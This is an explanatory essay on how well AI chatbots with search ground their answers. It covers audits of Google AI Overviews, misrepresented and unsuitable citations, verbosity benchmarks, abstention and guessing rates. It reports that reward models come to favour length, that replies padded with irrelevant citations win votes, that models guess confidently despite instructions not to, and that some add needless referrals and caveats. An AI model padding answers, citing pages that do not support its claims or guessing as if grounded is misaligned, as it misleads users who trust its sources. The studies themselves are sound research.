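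Wallat and colleagues accept that settling the matter would require looking inside the model. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) attempts this with activation patching, in which researchers replace some of the numbers inside a network and see whether its output changes. If replacing the output of one component makes a citation appear or disappear, that component helps to control citation. The researchers used their findings to correct some failures, including missing citations. Outsiders cannot do this with a closed commercial model, so audits of those products mostly measure whether the cited sources support the answers.

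### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google places AI Overviews, short generated answers with links, above its ordinary search results. More than two billion people see them, many without having chosen to use a chatbot. Two research teams audited them in 2026. One found that the cited pages supported 89% of claims, and the other found support for 47% of statements.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches between March 13 and April 21, and 7,583 of them produced an Overview. They downloaded the cited pages and had a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split each Overview into single facts. The same model then compared each fact with the pages. It sorted 98,020 claims as follows:

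| Label | What the cited pages contain | Example of a claim | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Direct support | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* | 84.6% |
| Vague | Looser or indirect support | The 2026 Oscars will end around 10:30 pm (a page gives that time for 2025) | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | Conflicting information | *Good Grief* came out in 2024 (another page has 2023) | 1.4% |
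| Incorrect | A contradiction | Artemis II orbits the Moon (it loops around without entering orbit) | 2.7% |
| Omitted | Nothing on the point | Coachella tickets are available on AXS | 7.0% |

The 11% of claims without support were spread so widely that only 41.9% of the Overviews had support for every claim.

An audit like this depends on how well the software extracts the claims. Two people checked 1,379 extracted claims from 100 Overviews and found only 24 faulty ones, half of which made no sense out of context. But they found 273 facts that the software had missed, about one in six of all the facts. Nobody knows how many of those had support. If none did, the overall share of supported facts would fall from 89% to about 74%.

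The checking stage did better. People agreed with 98 of 100 model verdicts, and the other two were too generous.

Other problems suggest that the 11% is too high. Xu and colleagues didn't download pages from YouTube, Facebook and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the references. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the Overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would drop to about 5%. Weather forecasts also change between when Google writes an Overview and when a researcher downloads the page. This is probably why the pages seemed to support only 48% of claims in the climate category, which consists largely of weather searches.

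In September, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026) sent Google 3,611 medical questions from HealthBench, a set OpenAI built to test health advice, and got 3,474 usable Overviews. In one question, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

The Overviews contained 24,060 statements, and the researchers could score 12,175 of them against a cited page. Most of the rest were headings, conversational remarks or factual statements with no citation. A classifier called HallOumi classified 47.1% of the 12,175 as supported by the cited pages.

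HallOumi was too strict. On a sample of 100 statements, it recognised 76.1% of those that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported (its specificity). Agnoli and colleagues corrected for this with a formula from medical screening:

corrected share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1), or 56.7%. Because the correction is based on only 100 statements, the true figure could plausibly be from 45% to 69%, still far below 89%.

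Agnoli and colleagues attribute the remaining gap partly to harder questions. Their questions had a median length of 31 words, whereas half of Xu and colleagues' searches were about sport. But support fell only from 52.2% on the simplest medical questions to 46.3% on the most complex. The medical subject doesn't explain much of the gap either, since Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of health claims, though from only 74 Overviews.

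The scoring rules probably matter more. Xu and colleagues counted a claim as supported if any page cited anywhere in the Overview supported it, while Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages cited for that claim. If the supporting page is cited only beside a different paragraph, the claim passes Xu's audit but fails Agnoli's.

The teams also divided the text differently. If a sentence contains three facts and the cited page supports two, Xu and colleagues would record two successes and one failure. HallOumi scores the sentence as a whole, so it would probably record one failure. It also checks long pages in sections, and at least one section has to support the sentence by itself, so a sentence that correctly combines facts from two pages can fail. Agnoli and colleagues then offset some of this strictness by passing a paragraph or bullet point if at least half of its factual sentences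 had support.

I think 89% is a fair estimate of how often the evidence is somewhere among the links, at least for trending searches. The 57% is closer to what happens when someone with a medical question clicks the link beside a sentence and reads that page. The second test is more realistic for users, because few people will read eight pages to check a paragraph.

Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the medical advice in the Overviews against criteria written by physicians, and found no correlation between these grades and the share of supported statements. Overviews with no citations earned 40.4% of the available points for accuracy and completeness, and those with citations earned 39.2%. Google's model may have written many of the answers from memory and found pages for them afterwards, which would be post-rationalisation. The pages may also have contained incomplete or outdated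 advice, and the study can't separate these explanations.

### Real pages of the wrong kind

The problem extends well beyond Google. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, put 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange sites to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity. People use these sites to ask experts about subjects such as medicine, law, programming and personal finance. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had a judge model compare each page with the sentence that cited it. (A later section covers the weaknesses of judge models.)

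Of 761,495 citations, 30.6% failed this comparison. The failure rate ranged from 12.3% for Claude Haiku to 44.9% for the worst model. In most cases, the cited page either fully supported the sentence or contained no basis for it.

The failure rate is close to the 25.5% that Liu and colleagues' precision figure implies for 2023, but the two studies' questions and scoring differ too much to show whether citations have improved since then. Seo and colleagues could download only 58% of the cited pages. They also judged each page alone, so a page that supplies half of a two-source sentence may have scored badly.

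They also asked whether the source was suitable for the subject. A personal blog may be fine for a recipe but not for a drug interaction. Overall, 27.1% of the citations were to unsuitable sources. No model did well at both choosing suitable sources and representing them accurately. Only 8.0% of GPT-5's citations were to unsuitable sources, but 42.3% misrepresented the page. Claude Haiku represented its sources much more accurately, but 30.1% of them were unsuitable.

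Models from the same company had similar profiles, and Seo and colleagues attribute this to the search engine that each company uses. That explanation is plausible for the choice of sources but less convincing for misrepresentation, since models from the same company also share training methods, and five companies are too few to separate the effect of training from that of the search engine.

Unsuitable sources are a particular problem in answers about the news. In May 2026, Forum AI published a study of how ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok answered more than 3,100 questions. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), 35% of the answers about foreign policy cited state-controlled outlets, such as Russia's RT and China's Global Times. RT is a reasonable source for what the Russian government claims, but not for whether those claims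 are true.

Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Forum AI also judged that 90% of the election answers failed on "accuracy, bias, or source selection". That number is hard to interpret because it combines factual errors with judgments about slant and which outlets to trust.

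### Wrong articles and dead links

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight chatbot search tools could identify news articles from excerpts. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave every tool an excerpt from each article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts that returned the original article among the first three results in an ordinary Google search.

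Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (2025) reports that AI search tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity was wrong 37% of the time and Grok 3 94%. DeepSeek credited the wrong source for 115 of its 200 excerpts. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free versions, but also more wrong ones, because they declined fewer queries.

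Many of the links didn't work. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 cited addresses that led to error pages, and it often invented an address even when it had identified the article correctly. Presumably the model wrote the addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results. Other links led to copies of the article on sites such as Yahoo News.

A link to a real article that doesn't support the chatbot's claim is harder to catch than a dead link, which is obvious to anyone who clicks on it. People may also be less likely to check a source whose name they recognize. Columbia Journalism Review quotes a warning from BBC News that audiences are more likely to trust an answer that cites a brand such as the BBC, even when the answer is wrong.

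The Tow Center's task was unusual, and the researchers ran each query only once. Some publishers blocked the tools' software from reading their sites, so the tools couldn't always have found the original. The models are now old, and the 60% figure shouldn't be used as an estimate for current products.

More recently, Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked chatbots about fake images and false claims before and after it had written about them. In the first round, Grok and ChatGPT said a video of a fire in Glasgow was from Tel Aviv. ChatGPT, Grok and two Gemini models accepted an AI-generated picture of Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II mission.

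Some errors persisted after Full Fact had written its articles. Both Gemini models still accepted the Artemis picture, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still dated a video of a September 2025 London march to May 2026. Grok denied that Zohran Mamdani was mayor of New York, which looks like an outdated answer. But Full Fact's list of errors doesn't show how often the chatbots were right, and many of the errors came from Gemini 2.5 models, which were already old.

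NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), from the same month, was more encouraging. NPR worked with NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, to write 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025. The chatbots did "surprisingly well". The type of question may explain some of the difference. Most of Full Fact's examples involved a picture or video, and a chatbot has to work out what a picture shows before it can search for a page about it.

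## Answering more than was asked

Chatbots usually make more claims than the user needs, partly because of how developers train them and partly because models tend to write more when they are uncertain.

### Six kinds of excess

Over-answering takes several forms, shown here as additions to "Alder Road Library closes at 4 pm today":

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Restating the question | "You asked what time Alder Road Library closes today." |
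| Background | "The library opened in 1911 with money from a local mill owner." |
| Neighbouring facts | "It closes at 7 pm on weekdays and doesn't open on Sundays." |
| Caveats | "Opening hours may change without notice." |
| Unrequested advice | "Saturdays can be busy, so arrive early and bring your library card." |
| Closing offers | "Would you like directions, or a list of other libraries nearby?" |

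A restated question and a closing offer take time to read but contain almost nothing that could be false. Background and neighbouring facts add new claims. The weekday and Sunday hours are fairly safe to add because they are in the same snippet as the Saturday hours, but the history is not. Advice rests on guesses about the user, who may only want to return a book. Caveats are the hardest to judge. "Hours may change" is true of any library on any day, but a warning about an early last entry is part of the answer.

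Real replies often combine several kinds of extra material. When asked who discovered penicillin, DeepSeek-V3.2 praised the question and named Alexander Fleming, though the name was all the user needed. It then described the contaminated Petri dish, the Oxford team that turned the discovery into a drug, wartime mass production and the 1945 Nobel Prize, and summarised all of this at the end.

### YapBench

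The penicillin reply comes from *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026), which introduces YapBench, a benchmark for measuring this excess. YapBench tests chatbots without search. Of its 304 English prompts, 126 are factual questions with short, stable answers, such as who wrote *1984*, and 118 ask for a single line of code or a single command. The other 60 contain too little to act on, such as a row of dots or the word "help", and call for a brief acknowledgement or request to clarify.

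For each prompt, the researchers wrote a minimal sufficient answer, which is the shortest reply that is still correct, clear and enough for a typical user. If they kept disagreeing about what was enough, they rewrote or dropped the prompt. They then scored each reply by its extra length:

YapScore = max(0, *L* − *B*)

Here *L* is the length of the reply in characters and *B* is the length of the minimal answer. In one worked example, the question is what the freezing point of water is in Celsius. The reply gives 0 °C, adds the Fahrenheit equivalent, specifies standard atmospheric pressure, and notes that impurities or changes in pressure can shift the freezing point slightly. It has 147 characters and the minimal answer, "0", has one, so the YapScore is 147 − 1 = 146. Elsewhere in the paper, the minimal answer to nearly the same question is "0°C", so choosing a baseline involves some judgment,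 though two characters hardly matter in a score of 146.

A model's overall score is the average of its median scores on the three groups of prompts:

YapIndex = (median for unclear prompts + median for factual questions + median for code) ÷ 3

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, had medians of 18, 36 and 14, which give it a YapIndex of 22.7, the lowest of the 76 entries. The highest was 1,427, for the Chinese model GLM-4.5. Some models were entered both with and without their reasoning mode.

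Many models were brief on one kind of prompt and wordy on another. GPT-5 had the lowest median excess on factual questions, at 8.5 characters, but its median on unclear prompts was 272.5. Grok 4.1 Fast showed the opposite pattern, with 263 extra characters on factual questions and 27 on unclear prompts. The factual questions most resemble what people look up with search, and on those the median excess was 50.5 characters for Claude Opus 4.5, 86.5 for Gemini 3 Pro and 303 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Fifty characters is a short sentence, so some leading models typically added little, and the penicillin reply is an extreme case.

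Among the 57 models with known release dates, Borisov and colleagues found a weak tendency for later ones to write more (a correlation of 0.21), but with so few models, a correlation that small could easily be chance. Some model families became wordier and others briefer. Claude Sonnet's YapIndex rose from 199.7 for version 3.5 to 285 for version 4.5, while Claude Haiku's fell from 401.2 to 333.2 between the same versions. The GLM family's fell from 1,427 for version 4.5 to 66.3 for version 4.7, which suggests that a developer can change this behaviour quickly.

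The researchers sent each prompt on its own, with no system prompt, so a product whose instructions ask for brevity might do better. They also didn't check whether replies were correct, reasoning that nearly any model could answer these questions. A short wrong answer would get a perfect score. The models date from 2025 or earlier.

There is less evidence about excess in search answers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations with chatbots that had search, and the replies to simple factual lookups averaged 168 words and 5.7 citations. Few lookups need that many words, but nobody can calculate the excess without minimal answers for comparison. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had a language model label each statement in a search answer as relevant to the query or not. The irrelevant statements were typically openers and closers with no factual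 content, such as "That's a great question!". Counting these would miss most of the background and related facts that the user didn't ask for, which do more to weaken grounding.

### Why longer answers win

Length bias starts with the people who rate answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 rated replies from PRISM, a public dataset collected in late 2023. The 1,396 participants first reported how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety. They then rated replies from up to four models to the same prompt. Length and other features the survey left out were at least as closely associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities it asked about. The median reply was only 57 words, though, so some raters may simply have preferred a full paragraph to a single sentence.

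A reward model trained on such ratings can learn to reward length, which is much easier to detect than accuracy. Shen and colleagues (2023, summarised by Borisov and colleagues) found that ordinary reward models favour longer replies even when the extra text doesn't make the reply more helpful.

A small bias in the reward score is enough to make a model's replies longer. If an extra paragraph raises a reply's score by 0.3, the longer reply should win 57% of comparisons with the shorter one, by the formula OpenAI used for WebGPT. A single rater would hardly notice that difference, but over many rounds of reinforcement learning, the model learns to add the paragraph routinely. A system that writes 64 answers and keeps the one with the highest score will also tend to keep a long one. Developers can counteract this by deducting points for length.

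Judge models, like human raters, tend to favor longer answers. Several studies that Borisov and colleagues review found that GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the longer of two answers of similar quality. Chiang and Lee (2024) gave models arithmetic questions that already stated the answer. The models wrote out needless calculations and sometimes introduced errors, and GPT-4 tended to prefer the long answers even when they were wrong and the short ones were right. Hu and colleagues (2024) attribute the preference for long answers mainly to the extra information they contain. That preference is sensible for a broad question, such as what caused a war, but not for one with a short answer, such as a closing time.

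In Search Arena, users put questions to two anonymous chatbots with search and voted for the better reply. Miroyan and colleagues collected more than 12,000 votes on 13 models between March and May 2025, then estimated how strongly features of a reply were associated with winning. The coefficient for length was 0.334, so, other things being equal, a reply one unit longer on the researchers' standardised scale would be expected to win about 58% of votes. For factual lookups, the coefficient was 0.156, which corresponds to about 54% of votes.

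Users therefore cared less about length when they wanted a single fact, but only 19% of the prompts were lookups of this kind. A reward model trained on all the votes without distinguishing between kinds of question would probably overestimate how much people want long answers to such lookups.

Padding a reply with links may work even better. For about 800 of the conversations, Miroyan and colleagues had a language model check whether each cited page supported its claim. The number of irrelevant citations was associated with winning almost as strongly (coefficient 0.27) as the number of supporting ones (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear association with winning. They stress that these results are correlational. Replies with more irrelevant citations may also have been more detailed in ways that users liked. Still, training a model on votes like these would do little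 to discourage it from making claims that the linked pages don't support.

### Saying more when unsure

Models also write more when they are uncertain of the answer. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) call this verbosity compensation, which they define as giving a reply that could be shorter without losing information, despite an instruction to be concise. They tested 14 models on questions with answers of at most three tokens, told the models to use a single phrase if possible, and counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. For four of the five question sets, the models also received text to answer from, such as a research paper, a group of documents or a book, which makes the task similar to answering from search results.

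GPT-4o was verbose on 29% of the questions on average, and on 50% of those about books and film scripts. Verbose replies were also less accurate. On the questions about research papers, concise replies contained 63% of the expected words on average, and verbose ones only 42%. Long replies should score higher on this measure, since they have more chances to include the right words. The gap was smaller on the other question sets, and verbose replies did better for a few combinations of model and question set.

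Some verbose replies seem to cover up the model's uncertainty. One model replied "It is very large" when asked for the size of a dataset, which was 3,029. Another listed pig, donkey and rabbit when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear. The correct answer was bunny costumes.

Zhang and colleagues suggest how this happens. When a model is confident that the answer is 16.5, the token that starts the number is much more probable than any other. When it is unsure, the probability is spread over many candidates, and a safe opening such as "The average" can be more probable than any specific number. A sentence can't end there, so the model has to keep writing. Consistent with this, they found that the models' measured uncertainty rose with the length of their replies.

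Wordiness may not cause the errors, because a hard question makes a model both less certain and more likely to be wrong. The three-token cut-off is also so strict that it counts "Chris Johnson 4.24 seconds" as a verbose answer to the question of who ran the fastest 40-yard dash, though few people would call that padding. The percentages therefore don't apply to ordinary chats, and the models are from 2024 or earlier. If a user asks for a single phrase and gets a paragraph, the model may be unsure. In an ordinary chat, length is a poor sign of uncertainty because training has made confident answers long as well.

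### What each added claim costs

In one of the two audits of Google's AI Overviews, the cited pages supported 89% of claims. If every claim had that chance of support, independently of the others, the chance that an answer with *n* claims was fully supported would be

chance that all are supported = 0.89ⁿ

If each claim has an 11% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, the chance that every claim in an answer is supported is 89% for one claim, 70% for three and 22% for 13, which was about the average number in an Overview. An answer with 13 claims would contain about 1.4 unsupported ones on average (13 × 0.11), whether or not the claims were independent.

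In fact, 42% of Overviews had full support, nearly double the 22% from the formula. This is partly because unsupported claims cluster. An Overview about the weather may have many, and one about an actor's age may have none. Overviews also vary in length, and the short ones often have full support. If half had three claims and half had 23, the average would still be 13, but the formula would give 70% for the short ones and 7% for the long ones, or about 39% overall.

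The formula also assumes that the first claim in an answer is no more reliable than the last. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people from memory, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. Software split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and, if necessary, Google results. About 94.5% of the facts were correct in the 100-word biographies and 90.5% in the 500-word ones. If the long biographies contained the same facts as the short ones plus four times as many new ones, the new facts would be about 89.5% correct, nearly double the error rate of the original facts. First sentences were 97.1% correct, compared with 92.0% for second sentences and 90.8% for everything after the first sentence.

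Zhao and colleagues considered three explanations for why accuracy falls as an answer gets longer. They favour the explanation that the model starts with the facts it is most likely to get right and then runs out of them. Accuracy fell more when the model kept writing about one topic than when it moved between several. They found no sign that early errors lead to later ones, since putting mistakes into the first sentence, such as a wrong birth date for Harrison Ford, did not make the later sentences less accurate. Having more text in the input did not reduce accuracy either. Within a biography, the next fact after an error was only slightly more likely to be wrong (a correlation of about 0.1), so the clustering in the Overviews probably comes mostly from differences between answers.

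Search could widen or narrow this gap, depending on where the additions come from. Those drawn from a page the chatbot has just read may be as well supported as the core answer, while those from memory have no retrieved evidence behind them. Zhao and colleagues' results don't establish which kind of addition is more common.

Adding information the user didn't request can introduce errors into a correct answer. When a YapBench question asked for the smallest planet in the solar system, Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto, which the user had not asked about, is larger than Mercury in diameter, at 2,377 km. This is false by the reply's own figures.

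Long answers written with search can contain many claims that their sources don't support. Venkit and colleagues examined deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a full report. The agents' listed sources didn't support 74.6% of statements from YouChat's agent and 97.5% of those from Perplexity's. A language model made these judgments, and it agreed only moderately with human annotators, so the exact figures are uncertain. The study doesn't show whether shorter reports from the same agents would have been better supported.

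Extra length also makes errors harder to catch. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026), the three best judge models disagreed with a human annotator on 4% to 5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, and on 18% to 19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer gives them more to disagree about, and an ordinary user is unlikely to check it as carefully as a paid annotator.

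### When a longer answer is better

A bare answer can mislead or look like a mistake. When asked for the largest desert in the world, Gemini 3 Pro answered Antarctica and explained that low rain and snowfall, not heat, makes a place a desert. Without that explanation, a user expecting the Sahara might reject the answer, and a user who meant hot deserts might not realize they need a different one. Borisov and colleagues cite this reply as an example of verbosity, which is fair for its final list of the three largest deserts but not for the explanation.

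Answers can also be too short for someone who lacks the context. In *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026), five annotators read 300 replies from AI agents as if they had requested the work. At least three of the five failed 191 of the replies. They marked where they got stuck, which was at missing definitions, references they couldn't resolve or missing background. The 300 replies were a test set, so this isn't a failure rate for agents in general. They came from long collaborations, where a reader has more to keep track of than in a question about a library.

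The content of the extra words matters more than their number. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) reports that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with better understanding, even after controlling for length. Students with harder problems may have received longer replies, so the study doesn't prove that shortening replies would help.

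Sometimes the missing detail concerns the source. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Claim-Gated Source-Risk Auditing for Generative Search* that an answer can cite a passage that supports it and still omit a relationship that changes how to read the passage. Suppose a user asks which of two blenders is quieter, and the cited test comes from the maker of the winning blender. "The first one" would be grounded, but the user would want to know who ran the test. Zhou and colleagues propose checking, among other things, that the answer relies on the source and that the relationship is material. They have tried their procedure only on artificial records, but asking whether a detail is material is a good test for any addition.

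People can still disagree about individual cases. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, had language models rate the wordiness of replies from 0 to 4 and compared the ratings with human labels. They started with deliberately conflicting instructions to be both thorough and brief, which Claude Opus 4.6 revised over several rounds. One reply answered a question about a chemical symbol and added facts about silicon, such as its atomic number and uses. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, gave it a 3 for slightly too much detail, but the human label was 2. Claude then added a rule that relevant extra facts are appropriate, and the judge still gave the reply a 3.

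The human label of 2 is ambiguous. In that run, Claude inferred from the pattern of labels that 2 meant "appropriate", but in another run it took 2 to mean "moderate length". The annotator may have thought the extra facts were fine, or may only have recorded that the reply was neither short nor long.

Users also differ in how long they want answers to be, and their direct requests show this better than their general priorities do. In the PRISM data, people who had asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Chen and colleagues found that the relative importance people gave to qualities such as creativity or factual accuracy did not predict how much weight they gave to length.

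## When the results fall short: guessing, declining or sending the user elsewhere

Suppose that on Thursday, December 24, a user asks when Alder Road Library closes that day. The chatbot finds the council's timetable, which gives 7 pm for weekdays but doesn't mention Christmas Eve. It could search again for the library's Christmas hours. It could give a partial answer, such as "It normally closes at 7 pm on Thursdays, but the council's page doesn't list Christmas Eve hours". It could guess by stating 7 pm as fact. It could abstain by saying that it didn't find the answer or doesn't know. Or it could refer the user to another source, such as the library's phone line.

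A chatbot can combine these options. If a second search also fails, the best reply is probably the partial answer with the phone number. Guessing is the most dangerous choice because the guess looks like a grounded answer and comes with a link to a real timetable. To avoid guessing, the model has to recognise that an official, up-to-date page about the right library doesn't answer the question.

### Sufficient context

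Many earlier studies sorted retrieved text by relevance, but a relevant page may not contain the answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a question asking which famous laboratory had the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error code is named after. A text explaining that a mistyped address can cause the error is relevant but doesn't help answer the question, while a text that places the room at CERN, the European physics laboratory, is enough to answer it.

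*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a retrieved text as sufficient context for a question if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the text. A system can apply this test before writing an answer because it needs only the question and the text, whereas the AIS test needs a finished answer to compare with the source.

The definition is strict about missing information. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille this weekend, it becomes sufficient. The definition doesn't require the text to be true, though, so the test can detect a missing answer but not a false or outdated one. The story about room 404 at CERN counts as sufficient even though it appears to be a legend, and last year's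 library timetable would too.

Joren and colleagues use the definition to separate two kinds of failure. If a model answers wrongly when the text was sufficient, the model misused what it had, and a better search wouldn't have helped. If the text was insufficient, the search failed first, and then the model failed to notice. They labelled 115 difficult pairs of questions and texts by hand and gave them to five models. The remaining answers were right:

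| Model | Sufficient text: declined | Sufficient text: wrong | Insufficient text: declined | Insufficient text: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.8% | 12.7% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.1% | 3.2% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.6% | 14.3% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 4.8% | 17.5% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 27B | 3.2% | 25.4% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

Claude was hardly ever wrong when the text was sufficient to answer the question, but it was wrong more than a third of the time when the text was insufficient. Better search would therefore remove most of Claude's errors on this set, whereas Gemma also made many errors when the text contained the answer. Only 52 of the pairs had insufficient text, so a single answer changes the error rate for that group by about two percentage points. All five models are from 2024.

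The researchers also tested larger question sets, using Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether the text was sufficient. Its labels had matched 93% of those assigned by hand. On these sets, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially when a question required combining several facts. But they also answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the text was insufficient. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, such as whether the United States will have a total eclipse this year. In other cases, the text contained part of the answer and the model supplied the rest.

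A chatbot that declined whenever the text was insufficient would therefore lose many right answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a simple statistical model to predict errors from the sufficiency label and the language model's own confidence. The system declines when the predicted risk of error passes a chosen threshold. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of right answers by up to 2% to 10% among the questions that the models still answered.

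Training a model to decline was less successful. The researchers replaced the answers in a fifth of 2,000 training examples with "I don't know", then trained a small Mistral model on the full set. On one set of multi-step questions, the model's rate of declining fell from 11.8% before training to between 1% and 2% afterwards, while its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. The model may have learned to give definite answers because most of the examples still ended in one.

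Retrieved text may make models too willing to answer. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly when given no text and 66.1% when given insufficient text. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because questions with insufficient search results are likely to be harder than average. But Xie and colleagues also found that search makes models less likely to abstain on unanswerable questions.

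### Searching again

A sufficiency check can also prompt another search. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google product for businesses that works this way. In its example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications on leaving hospital, the patient's diet, and any allergic reactions during the stay. The system searches the records and drafts an answer. A component then compares the question, the draft and the retrieved text, and lists what is missing. It finds the medications and the diet but nothing about allergies, so the system searches again for terms such as "rashes" and repeats the check before writing the final answer.

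This can keep a system from giving up too early. One test question asks which of the two most-watched television finales in the United States ran longer, and by how much. A system that searches only for viewing figures may identify *M\*A\*S\*H* and *Cheers*, find no running times, and give up. Searching for each running time gives 150 minutes for *M\*A\*S\*H* and about 98 for *Cheers*. Google reports that the system answered 90.1% of 824 such questions correctly when it also had to choose among four collections of documents. Google compared it with a simpler system that lacked the planning and the rewritten queries as well as the sufficiency check, so the result doesn't show how much the check contributed.

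More searching also has drawbacks. Wang, Ma and Kumar point out in *Retrieval Augmented Question Answering* (2025) that a longer input is more likely to include the needed fact but also brings in irrelevant text, which makes answers worse. If the council hasn't posted Christmas Eve hours, more searching won't find them. At some point the chatbot has to stop searching and choose another option.

### How often models guess

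Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, regularly publishes figures on guessing. Its test, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The questions have short, exact answers and are meant to be hard for anyone but an expert. One asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The model gets no documents or search tool, so the test measures memory alone. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

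A judge model then sorts the replies into correct, partially correct, incorrect and not attempted. What the company calls the hallucination rate is

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted)

This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 24 wrong and declines 16. Its rate is 24 ÷ 40, or 60%, although only 24% of its replies are wrong.

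Leading models differ widely in how often they guess, even when given the same instruction not to. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's newest models, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' October article on Gemini 4 Carbon put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%.

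The rate can change quickly between versions. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a drop from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 59% looks slightly worse, unless the test changed in between. The current version of the test has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

A low rate doesn't make a model useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Its rate was 81%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest, or about 49% of all questions (0.61 × 0.81). Claude Haiku 4.5 answered only 16% correctly, but its rate was 26%, so it was wrong on about 22% of all questions. A user might prefer GPT-5 if they could check its answers, and Haiku otherwise.

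These figures are a poor guide to how a chatbot with search will behave, because it can look up facts it doesn't know. In April, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a rate of 86% for GPT-5.5. Yet when researchers gave GPT-5.5 a search tool and asked it about voting rules, it was the most accurate of six models. A tendency to guess may matter more when a search finds nothing useful, but AA-Omniscience doesn't test this.

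Whether a guess is worthwhile depends on what a mistake would cost. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one costs λ points, an answer with probability *q* of being right earns on average

*q* − λ(1 − *q*), which is above zero only when *q* > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

Pham Van and Tran's scoring sets λ at 1, which gives their threshold of one half. When the penalty for a mistake is nine times the reward for a right answer, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure. GopherCite's option to decline low-scoring answers worked like such a threshold. The formula gives declining a value of zero, but in practice that value depends on what the user gets instead. A link to the right page may get them most of the way to an answer, while "I don't know" gives them no help.

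### Needless referral

A referral is needless when the chatbot had found the information or could have found it. The chatbot may give a link instead of an answer, as in the reply that sent the user to the library's website when the closing time was in the first search result. It may give the closing time and then add "Please check the official website to confirm", although the time came from that website. Or it may offer to look up what the user has already asked for. Extracted copies of Claude's early instructions encouraged such offers in doubtful cases, and later ones tell it to search without asking.

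Few studies directly measure needless referral. Researchers can call a referral needless only if they know the answer was in the search results or easy to find, and the usual scoring doesn't record that. AA-Omniscience puts every reply without an answer into a single category. A judge model that checks only for the right answer would pass "4 pm, but please check the website" despite the unnecessary advice.

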